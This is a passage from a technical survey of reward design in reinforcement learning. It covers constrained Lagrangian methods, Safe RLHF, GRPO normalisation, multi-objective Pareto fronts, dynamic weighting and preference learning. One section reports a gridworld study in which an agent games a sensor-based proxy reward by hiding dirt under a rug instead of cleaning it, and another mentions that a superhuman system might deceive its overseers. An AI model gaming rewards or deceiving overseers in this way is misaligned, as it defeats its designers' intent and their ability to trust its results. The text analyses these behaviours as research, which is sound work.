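A threshold is easier to choose than a weight only if the designer knows what the threshold means. Roy and colleagues mention that some earlier researchers had to train an unconstrained agent to find a plausible range of costs. They instead use only indicator costs, which are 1 or 0 like the terms in their grid search. The average cost is then the share of steps on which a behaviour occurs, so "in lava at most 1% of the time" becomes a threshold of 0.01.

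They also changed how the multipliers grow. A limit that the agent takes a long time to meet can push its multiplier so high that the updates become destructive. Roy and colleagues therefore make the weights sum to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

The algorithm adjusts the numbers $z_k$, $a_0$ is a reference value, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the main reward. Normalisation turns a collision penalty of 30 into a weight of 30/31 on collisions and 1/31 on the main reward, which keeps the ratio but bounds the size of the update. In a test of this method, an agent was given the impossible requirement of never touching the ground for 7.5 million steps of training, and then a feasible requirement replaced it. Training remained stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing and performance collapsed.

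Normalisation gives nearly all the weight to the constraints while several of them are violated, so the agent has little reason to learn the task. Roy and colleagues therefore add success as another constraint, such as reaching the goal in 99% of episodes. In the final version, which they call a bootstrap constraint, the dense main reward receives the larger of its own weight and the success constraint's weight. The agent can then learn from progress towards the goal before ever reaching it.

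They tested these pieces in the same arena as their grid search. They added a speed limit and a rule that the agent stay on the ground at least 60% of the time, for a total of five requirements. Each version trained for ten million steps with five random seeds.

| Training | Requirements | Task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | None met | Learned quickly |
| Five constraints | All met | Not learned |
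| Five constraints and a success constraint | All met | Learned |
| The same, with the bootstrap | All met | Learned much faster |

In the second row, the agent found a trivial way to satisfy every limit and could not abandon it without breaking one, like a car that stays parked. The method also worked with four requirements on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and jump pads, where training took up to 50 million steps.

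Their grid search found no good policy when there were three requirements, so using constraints is a large improvement, even allowing for the grid search's shorter runs. Constraints did not remove all tuning. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.03 in the arena and 0.00005 on the large map, and the success threshold fell from 99% to 80%.

If a constraint limits the share of steps in which an event occurs, an agent can satisfy it by taking more steps instead of causing fewer events. For example, a delivery robot that collides once in 100 steps can halve its collision rate by standing still for another 100, which makes nobody safer. Limiting the number of events per trip avoids this.

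### Constraints against tuned penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the general case for constraints in *Position*. They argue that a badly chosen penalty means solving the wrong problem, whereas the problem is still the right one, though poorly solved, if the multiplier's step size is badly chosen. In one of their examples, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as multiplier step sizes, 15 came that close. The constrained classifier reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came nearest the target. They acknowledge that a finer search between penalties of 1 and 2.15 might well have found a good one.

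Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make designers more accountable, because relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision that others can contest, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. This seems right, and it would hold even if the two methods produced identical policies. For preferences without a clear threshold, however, such as a smoother ride, they consider a penalty more natural.

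Their experiments use supervised learning, where the data do not depend on the policy. The most thorough test in reinforcement learning produced less favorable results. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and picked the one that best matched each of two cost limits. They compared these fixed multipliers with the ordinary update and a PID update, using ten seeds each. The whole study took 2,480 runs.

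Counting from their average results, the 16 combinations of task and limit came out as follows:

| Multiplier | Average cost within the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen by search | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining case, all three methods exceeded the limit. Some results were over the limit by very little, such as an average cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25, so the differences between rows are less certain than they look. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. They tested only one setting of the PID update, with the term for rising costs switched off.

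Automatic multipliers still need less tuning, because the fixed values required a sweep of 25 multipliers per task and did no better. A fixed value found on one task would also have been of little use on another. In a similar sweep in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest multiplier that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level ranged from 1 to 30 across five tasks.

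Automatic multipliers also need tuning. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the OmniSafe software that Spoor and colleagues used, a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to constraint violations. This is a milder form of the trade-off in hand-tuned weights. A Lagrangian method can also have little effect. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports logs in which the multiplier's effect was negligible, so a designer should check that the multiplier changed before crediting it with a safe result.

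### Constrained training with GRPO

GRPO's normalisation causes trouble for multipliers as it does for fixed weights. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if the algorithm adds rewards and costs before normalising, the multiplier $\lambda_k$ has an effective value of

$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S},$$

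where $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the weighted total. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, raising one changes the influence of the others. In a driving task, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum and compliance still fell short, while the car's progress kept improving. Normalising each term separately, as in GDPO, made the policy respond when a multiplier rose.

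The driving experiment started from a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on human driving. Girgis and colleagues limited at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction to 1% each. The benchmark scores a scene zero if the car does any of these things or runs a red light. Otherwise, the score averages measures such as progress and comfort.

| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stayed on the road, real scenes |
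|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO on the benchmark score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| Equal weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| Weights informed by the model's weak points | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| Constrained PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

The two weighted rows and the constrained GRPO row all normalise each term separately. Constraints clearly worked better than fixed weights, which made the car drive worse than imitation alone. But Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap. Training on the benchmark score itself also did badly. Because the score falls to zero after any serious violation, it is a faithful reward but hard to learn from.

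No method met the limit for staying on the road. The constrained GRPO car left the road in 7.2% of real scenes and 17% of synthetic ones, against a limit of 1%. The test scenes were not in its training data, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it elsewhere. A fixed penalty has the same weakness, but people are less likely to mistake it for a guarantee.

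Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics, with brevity as the main reward and correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. Because correctness, the important aim, is a constraint, easy gains in brevity cannot make up for losing it. With constrained GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly using about 257 tokens per answer, compared with 76.8% and 127 tokens under GDPO. This difference partly reflects a different trade-off between accuracy and length rather than better training. At 1.5 billion parameters, however, constrained GRPO was more accurate (71.2% against 62.9%) with answers of almost the same length. Constrained PPO did about as well as constrained GRPO on the largest model but much worse on the two smaller ones.

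### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of constraints in language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on its scores. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, Safe RLHF trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harmfulness, then solves

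$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

for prompts $x$ and responses $y$. PPO updates the model, with a KL penalty, while the algorithm adjusts the multiplier.

The constraint applies to the average cost across responses. If harmless responses can score below zero, then 99 responses at −1 and one at +50 average −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Several later methods tighten the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests whether the finished model meets the limit with high statistical confidence. On three small models, the method produced safe models with high probability. The test also concerns expected cost, so it guards against sampling error in the average but not against a rare terrible response. *Safe Inference-Time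 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Researchers disagree about whether the multiplier should adapt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same kind of problem, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's parameters unchanged and makes the trade-off as the model generates text. All of these methods define harm by the cost model's scores.

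### A cleaning robot and a rug

A small study from October 2026 shows how much depends on the definition of the cost. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five room with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so covering dirt scores as well as removing it. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

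An agent trained on the proxy covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and 1 for still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The new agent covered no patches and delivered two of the four.

Osei presents this as constrained reinforcement learning, but the multiplier stays at 2 throughout, and there is no threshold for it to respond to. In practice it is a hand-set penalty. It works because of an identity that Osei proves for this room. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands, so

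$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}.$$

Subtracting twice the cost from the proxy leaves the true reward minus the cost. With a penalty of 1, the agent would have been training on the true reward, apart from discounting and shaping. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can repair a proxy when the designer knows every way the agent can cheat and can measure each one.

Even then, the penalty was not enough by itself. The second agent also took half of each training batch from demonstrations of actual cleaning, which the first agent did not have. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent drifted back towards its old behaviour. Osei did not test demonstrations without the penalty, and both agents trained on a single room layout.

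The paper reports that the final agent had a cost of 1 and covered no dirt, so the agent must have ended the episode holding a patch it had picked up. This contradicts the paper's claim that the agent did not abandon dirt. Discounting may have contributed, because at the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later is discounted to less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up the dirt.

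Osei also derives a guarantee that the true reward could never fall more than $K$ below the proxy in a version that stopped the agent after $K$ acts of cheating. Osei has not yet trained an agent this way. The guarantee would also hold for an agent that did nothing, so it does not show that the agent would be useful.

### Choosing and keeping a limit

A limit can be as arbitrary as a weight. In one of Spoor and colleagues' tasks, a one-legged robot had to hop quickly under a speed limit. With the ordinary update, its return was 1,683 whether the cost limit was 25 or 400, but the average cost rose from 25 to 358. The looser limit allowed many more violations without improving the return. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing several limits, which brings back some of the repeated training that constraints were supposed to avoid.

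The multiplier can help here because it measures how much the best return would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. For limits up to 0.1, the delivery robot's best return is $5 + 30d$, so allowing one more collision per 100 trips raises it by 0.3, the equivalent of three steps of travel. A designer who thinks avoiding that collision is worth much more than 0.3 should tighten the limit.

Once the agent meets a limit, it has no reason to reduce harm further. Suppose the robot is allowed 0.1 collisions per trip, and a new corridor opens that takes 21 steps and carries a 1% collision risk. The old fast route returns 8 and the new one 7.9, so the robot stays on the old route and collides on one trip in ten to save a single step. Any collision penalty above about 1.1 would have made it switch. Where less harm is always better, it makes sense to combine a limit with a penalty.

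The limit also applies to an average over trips, so even with the ideal mixture, anyone who encounters the robot on a fast trip faces twice the permitted risk. Averages over training runs have the same problem. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues' PID agents had an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39 across seeds, so some of them must have exceeded the limit. A company that deploys a single agent could get one of these. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) handles stricter limits, such as a cap on the cost of every episode or on the average cost of the worst ones, by letting the agent see how much cost it has accumulated so far and penalising episodes that exceed the limit. For the delivery robot, a cap of zero collisions on every trip would mean always taking the slow route.

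A Lagrangian method also does not protect anyone during training. In the oscillation example, the multiplier needed 30 updates to reach its break-even value. If each update used 100 trips, the robot would have had about 300 collisions by then. Such collisions do not matter in a simulator or a video game, which was Roy and colleagues' application.

The feedback is unreliable when harm is rare. With a limit of one injury in 10,000 trips and 100 trips per update, the multiplier falls slightly in about 99 of every 100 updates, then rises by 99 times as much in the one that includes an injury. A smaller step size reduces these jumps but delays the response to a real increase in danger.

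A constraint cannot correct a faulty measurement either. Suppose again that only the front bumper registers collisions, and that the robot can reverse along the fast route in 25 steps with the same 10% risk. Reversing gives a return of 7.5 and registers no collisions. The best policy under a limit of 0.05 drives forwards on half its trips and backwards on the other half, for a return of 7.75. The multiplier settles at 5 instead of 30, and the logged rate is exactly 0.05 collisions per trip, although the true rate is 0.1.

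## Policies that cover many trade-offs, and weights that change during training

A designer who uses constraints or fixed weights has to choose the limits or weights before training. Multi-policy methods train for many trade-offs at once, so that someone can pick one afterwards. In dynamic weighting, an algorithm changes the weights during training. Researchers often justify both approaches by pointing to outcomes that no fixed weights can select.

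### An outcome that no weights select

Suppose the delivery robot serves two floors, and the designer records the share of each floor's parcels that it delivers in a day. Under policy A, the robot spends the whole day on the first floor and scores (1, 0). Under policy B, it spends the whole day on the second and scores (0, 1). Under policy C, it goes back and forth, loses time waiting for the lift and scores (0.4, 0.4). If these are the only policies, all three belong to the Pareto front, because switching from any one to another lowers the share delivered on one of the floors.

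With a weight of $w$ on the first floor and $1-w$ on the second, A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$ and C scores 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so C never scores highest. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) uses the term convex coverage set for the outcomes that are best under some weighting. A and B belong to this set, but C doesn't because it lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from A to B.

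*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such cases that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a front. That is true if the robot must always follow the same one of these three policies. But it could also toss a coin each morning to choose between A and B, which averages (0.5, 0.5) and beats C on both floors. By changing the odds, the designer can reach any point on the line between the average outcomes of any two policies. So if the designer cares about average returns and allows randomising between episodes, the front has no non-convex parts.

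Weights still can't make a coin toss between A and B the only best policy. At equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them score 0.5, and the same kind of tie makes Lagrange multipliers oscillate.

The average may also be the wrong thing to measure. If the parcels contain medicine, the coin toss leaves one floor with nothing every day. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the utility of the average returns from the average utility of each episode. If the utility $u$ is the smaller of the two shares, and $\mathbf{R}$ is the pair of shares on a given day, the coin toss gives

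$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]) = \min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})] = 0.$$

C scores 0.4 on both measures, so it is the best choice when each day has to be balanced. It may also be the best choice if the operator needs a predictable robot and forbids choosing between A and B at random, although a robot with access to the date could alternate between them instead.

A single reward can select C even when each day has to be balanced. The designer can set the reward at the end of the day to the smaller of the two shares, so that C receives 0.4 and the other policies receive nothing. This reward is sparse, but it is still a scalar, so the example shows a limit of weighted sums, not of scalar rewards in general.

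Lu and colleagues add that a language model's objectives are highly non-convex in its parameters. This can leave training stuck with a poor policy, but it does not imply that the Pareto front has non-convex regions. Alegre and colleagues describe the Pareto fronts in continuous robot control as typically convex.

### Is a single reward enough?

The limit of weighted sums is part of a broader dispute. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reject the premise that the reward can be a single number, though they do not object to reward maximisation itself.

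Silver and colleagues argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss the concave parts of a front, though the coin toss weakens this objection. They also point out that no number can represent a lexicographic ordering, under which no gain in speed justifies any increase in collisions. This is correct, but a large weight often leads to the same choice. With the two routes from the earlier examples, any collision penalty above 30 makes the robot take the slow route, as the lexicographic rule would. A preference about averages, such as equal service to both floors over a month, is harder for Silver and colleagues to explain, because no weights make the even mixture the only best policy.

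Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case that a solution to the general problem would cover. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They are right mathematically, but an agent with a vector reward still needs a rule for trading one objective against another before it can act. The practical advantage of the vector is that this rule can change without the agent having to start learning again.

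The two sides also disagree about which abilities a single reward can produce. Vamplew and colleagues accept that it can produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language. They doubt that it prepares an agent for new goals, because the agent has only observed a single reward number. They also cite animals, which have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Yet evolution produced those drives by selecting for reproductive success alone, which fits the view of Silver and colleagues at least as well. Vamplew and colleagues answer that designers who can specify several objectives have no reason to wait for them to emerge in a system.

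Teoh and colleagues later found some evidence that separate objectives help even when the goal stays the same. They trained agents to control a simulated one-legged robot while friction, body masses and joint damping varied. The usual reward for this task combines forward speed, control effort and a bonus for not falling. Several multi-objective agents earned more of this reward than an agent trained directly on it with the SAC algorithm. In its best episodes, one multi-objective agent put a weight of 0.84 on speed under normal conditions. On a slippery floor, it put 0.52 on speed and 0.40 on torso height, which kept the robot upright. The SAC agent learned one behaviour for all conditions.

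Teoh and colleagues found the best weights for each setting by comparing scores afterwards. They gave SAC an equal number of attempts, so the comparison is reasonable, but an agent in a new building would need another way to choose its weights. The multi-objective agents were also far from adapting well in general. On a scale where 1 means matching the best known trade-offs, the top method scored between 0.07 and 0.66 across the six groups of tasks.

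### The safety case for separate objectives

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and build a corporation. They present this as intelligence developing from a simple reward. Vamplew and colleagues compare the example to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

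They argue that nobody should expect to specify a reward correctly on the first attempt, and that priorities change after a system is in use. The engineers of a self-driving car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for deploying it. The people who are responsible need to see how travel time, energy use and harm trade off against one another.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system learns a set of policies, an overseer or the system itself selects one, and the overseer reviews what happened. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can select another policy without retraining. The stored alternatives also help to explain an accident, because they show what the system would have done under a different trade-off.

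A weighted sum offers part of this benefit, because engineers can log progress, energy use and collisions separately even if the agent trains on their total. But they can't learn from the log what other policies would have done. Separate objectives also don't protect anything the designer forgot to list. For example, giving the pebble collector a second objective for saving energy would not make people any safer. Vamplew and colleagues claim greater transparency, not guaranteed control, and acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers.

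### Choosing the weights after training

AMOR, which Alegre and colleagues developed at Disney Research, trains a policy that takes the reward weights as an input. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws seven random weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely, and keeps them fixed until the episode ends.

A second network estimates the expected return for each of the seven reward terms separately. The algorithm combines the resulting advantages with the weights of the current episode:

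$$\nabla_\theta\big[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{J}\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{w})\;\, \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{A}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a vector of advantages $\mathbf{A}$ in place of a single one. Because the policy takes $\mathbf{w}$ as an input, it can learn to move smoothly when the smoothness weight is high and to copy the recorded movement closely when that weight is low. What it learns under one set of weights carries over to similar sets.

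The benefit was clearest on the physical robot. With equal weights, its joints jittered much more during a dance than they had in simulation. Raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter and brought the real movements closer to the simulated ones. The double pirouette needed weights that changed during the movement, favoring velocity at the start to build up enough spin, then smoothness at the end. Alegre and colleagues report that their earlier fixed-weight controller could not perform movements this demanding.

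They also trained another network to choose the weights from moment to moment. Its reward depended on how well the robot's movements fooled a classifier trained to distinguish them from recorded human motion. On a simulated humanoid, the average joint error fell from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55. The gain is modest, and the comparison did not include hand-tuned weights.

AMOR still requires manual scaling. Before applying the weights, it multiplies each reward term by a scale based on earlier work. The scale for sudden changes in the motor commands is 1.5 on the robot and 0.00001 on the humanoid. Covering every trade-off also lowered the total reward compared with a policy that used fixed equal weights. Alegre and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with longer training but did not test this.

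### Measuring a whole front

A single score can't describe a method that produces many policies. Researchers usually report the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that the policies dominate, measured from a reference point that is worse than all of them. Take two policies with scores of (4, 1) and (2, 3) and a reference point of (0, 0). The first covers a rectangle with an area of 4 and the second covers one with an area of 6. The rectangles overlap in an area of 2, so the hypervolume is

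$$4 + 6 - 2 = 8.$$

Adding a policy at (3, 2) raises it to 9. Adding one at (2, 1) changes nothing, because the existing policies already dominate it.

The choice of reference point can change which method looks better. Measured from (0, 0), a policy at (4, 1) has a hypervolume of 4 and one at (1, 3) has a hypervolume of 3. Moving the reference point to (−10, 0) changes these to 14 and 33. Teoh and colleagues recommend rescaling every objective to the range of the best known front before measuring. Even after rescaling, hypervolume still gives credit for covering trade-offs that nobody wants.

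### What more objectives cost

If weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible sets for two objectives, 66 for three, 8,008 for seven and more than three million for 16. Training a separate policy for each set becomes impractical as objectives are added, so multi-policy methods have to reuse what they learn across sets.

Zhao, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced Pareto-front tracking in *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The method finds policies for many trade-offs by moving along the Pareto front. It first trains one policy for each objective alone. Starting from each one, it repeatedly updates the policy to improve the other objectives, then to improve all objectives together, and saves the policies that no other policy dominates. It then finds the largest gap in the front, trains a new policy aimed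 at that gap, and tracks outwards from there.

Zhao and colleagues compared tracking with two evolutionary methods, which train a whole population of policies at once, on seven simulated robot tasks. With TD7, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, tracking achieved a larger hypervolume with about 78% fewer simulation steps on average. But much of the improvement in hypervolume came from TD7. When tracking used PPO, as the evolutionary methods did, it still took about 67% fewer steps, but its hypervolume was mostly similar to theirs. On the four-legged Ant, its hypervolume was about half that of the better evolutionary method.

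One robot, a simulated hopper, appeared with both two and three objectives:

| Method | Steps, two objectives | Steps, three objectives | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking with TD7 | 19.2 million | 39.0 million | 103% |
| Tracking with PPO | 27.0 million | 55.7 million | 106% |
| Evolutionary methods | 85.2 million | 135.2 million | 59% |

Tracking used fewer steps in both cases, but its step count grew faster. Zhao and colleagues set these step budgets, so the table does not show how many steps each method needed to reach a given quality.

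Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, reduced training time by running thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics card. Their algorithm, MORLAX, uses a hypernetwork, which takes a set of reward weights and outputs the parameters of a complete policy network. They found that running many simulations on each of a few sets of reward weights often worked better than giving every simulation its own set.

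On five simulated robots, MORLAX matched the best hypervolume of an older hypernetwork method 22 to 271 times faster. For the Cheetah robot, the time fell from 83 minutes to under two and a half. The older method ran its simulations on ordinary processors, so the speedup reflects both an improved algorithm and better use of hardware. With more training, MORLAX increased the hypervolume by only 3% on Cheetah but by a factor of about 2.5 on Hopper.

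Janwani and colleagues then trained a simulated version of the humanoid robot BRUCE on six objectives in 2 hours and 11 minutes. They contrast this with AMOR's five days, but AMOR's policy had to copy movements from about nine hours of recordings, while BRUCE's only had to walk at a commanded speed and direction. A two-hour run is still short enough for designers to repeat several times a day after changing a reward term. The trained policies that swung their arms walked faster and more efficiently than those with rigid arms.

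When there are many objectives, combining some of them before training can help. Park and Sung did this for a traffic light with 16 incoming lanes and one waiting-time reward per lane. Their method learns four combined rewards, each a weighted average of all 16 with positive weights. A policy that is Pareto-optimal for the combined rewards is also Pareto-optimal for the original ones, because raising one lane's reward without lowering another's would raise all four averages.

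The method's hypervolume was 38 times that of the same algorithm with all 16 rewards. In 16 dimensions, a modest gain in each reward can produce a ratio this large, since making a box 25% longer on every side multiplies its volume by more than 35. Combining rewards also removes some choices. A city that later wanted to favour a single lane might be unable to do so with the four remaining weights.

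### Letting the weights move during training

Lu and colleagues wanted one good language model rather than a range of policies. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required a correct answer, the conciseness reward compared a response's length with the average of previous responses, and the clarity reward depended on explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". They argue for changing the weights because some objectives stop improving early, after which a fixed weight wastes effort on them.

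Their simpler method, hypervolume-guided adaptation, keeps the weights that a person chose. After each update, it tests the model and calculates how much hypervolume the new result adds to the front found so far, $\Delta\text{HV}$. It then multiplies every reward in the next update by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV}),$$

which lies between 0.5 and 2. Progress on the front therefore leads to larger updates, but the ratios between the weights never change.

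This should have almost no effect under standard GRPO, because the normalisation cancels any factor that all the rewards share. The GRPO results fit this. Compared with fixed weights, average response length fell from 701 to 619 tokens in the accuracy-focused setting but rose from 650 to 731 in the efficiency-focused one, and accuracy barely changed. With REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, the adaptation improved all three objectives in two of the three settings.

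The more ambitious method, gradient-based optimisation, does change the balance. It computes the gradient of each objective, $\nabla J_i$, and scores the objective by how well that gradient agrees with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}.$$

The ratio $\eta/\mu$ sets how fast the weights move. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others.

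Lu and colleagues compared this method with three fixed settings, which put a weight of 0.5, 0.334 or 0.25 on accuracy and divided the rest about equally. These are the results for the nearly equal weights and for the moving ones, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run:

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| | Moving | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
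| REINFORCE | Equal | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| | Moving | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Equal | 82.0% | 847 | 0.937 |
| | Moving | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

Weights that changed during training did at least as well as one fixed setting on every measure. They also beat the other two fixed settings, except that one of these was a point more accurate under RLOO, another policy gradient method.

But these runs used an unusual training set-up, with a decaying learning rate and almost no limit on the size of policy changes. The fixed-weight runs from the hypervolume experiments used the same model and problems but more ordinary settings. In those runs, GRPO with the efficiency-focused weights reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, practically the same as the moving weights. RLOO with the same fixed weights reached 83.0% with 565 tokens. Lu and colleagues report that moving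 weights still performed better in further tests that used the same learning rate for every method. Still, the training settings seem to have mattered about as much as the choice between fixed and moving weights.

They also compared both methods with PAMA, another algorithm for combining objectives, which they had to rebuild because its code was not public. The rebuilt version's accuracy was below 40%, and its responses averaged more than 1,900 tokens against a limit of 2,048, so beating it is little evidence for a new method.

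Training with moving weights took about six fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70, to reach its best results. But because it requires computing separate gradients, it took an average of 24 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume method.

### Who decides the trade-off?

During training, the weight on conciseness fell quickly from 0.333 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues attribute this to conciseness being easier to learn. Even with the lower weight, responses became shorter than with fixed weights.

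The formula suggests that conciseness also loses weight because the other two objectives overlap. Models that Lu and colleagues trained only for accuracy or only for clarity remained similar to each other, while one trained only for conciseness moved in a different direction. Suppose accuracy and clarity both have the gradient (1, 0) and conciseness has (0, 1). The sum is (2, 1), so accuracy and clarity each score 2 and conciseness scores 1, although all three gradients are equally large.

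Suppose the delivery robot's rewards for progress and speed both have the gradient (1, 0), and the collision penalty has (−0.5, 0) because avoiding people slows the robot down. The gradients sum to (1.5, 0), so progress and speed score 1.5 and the collision term scores −0.75. The algorithm then reduces the collision weight because safety conflicts with the other aims, which would worry the robot's designer. A Lagrange multiplier would instead rise if the robot exceeded its collision limit.

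Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded, which prevents any weight from reaching zero. But the bound grows exponentially with the size of the gradients and the number of objectives, so a collision weight could still fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

The method is meant for cases in which nobody has stated a preference among the objectives, but it has one built in. It is derived by choosing the weights that most improve the unweighted sum of all the objectives at the next step, so every objective counts equally in whatever units the designer used. Splitting speed into two similar rewards would make speed count twice. The designer therefore sets the trade-off when choosing the rewards and their units, perhaps without noticing.

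A designer can limit the drift by setting a minimum weight for safety terms and recording how the weights change. When objectives conflict, someone still has to choose a trade-off. With two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lu and colleagues found that shorter responses consistently reduced accuracy and that their methods helped little. In such cases, training leaves a range of checkpoints to choose from, some more accurate and others more concise.

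## Inferring weights from human judgments

Most of the methods so far need someone to supply weights, limits or a range to search. People are poor at choosing these numbers. Bıyık (2020) notes in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that people have difficulty putting a reward value even on behaviour they have just watched. Experts who write rewards also often describe the wrong task. Choosing the better of two outcomes is easier, so some researchers collect these choices and infer the weights from them.

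In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) had people draw traffic rules for a factory robot, such as speed limits and areas to avoid. The software then showed each person pairs of routes, some of which broke a rule to save time. Once people saw how much time their rules added, they wanted less strict ones. Nearly everyone accepted some violations, and within 20 choices the robot's performance rose by 14% on average.

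### What one comparison rules out

Suppose the delivery robot loses 0.1 per step and an unknown amount $P$ per collision. Trip A takes 20 steps and includes a collision. Trip B takes 120 steps and has none. Someone who prefers B thinks avoiding the collision is worth more than 100 extra steps, so $P$ must be above 10. If the designer initially believed that $P$ lay between 0 and 100, seven comparisons that each halved the remaining range would narrow it to less than 1.

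With more weights, each answer settles less. If trip A also includes two close passes, each with a penalty $Q$, the same preference shows only that $P + 2Q > 10$. Collisions alone could explain the choice ($P = 12$, $Q = 0$), and so could close passes alone ($P = 0$, $Q = 6$). In general, if $\Phi$ is the vector of each reward term's total over a trip, preferring B to A implies

$$\mathbf{w}^\top(\Phi_B - \Phi_A) > 0,$$

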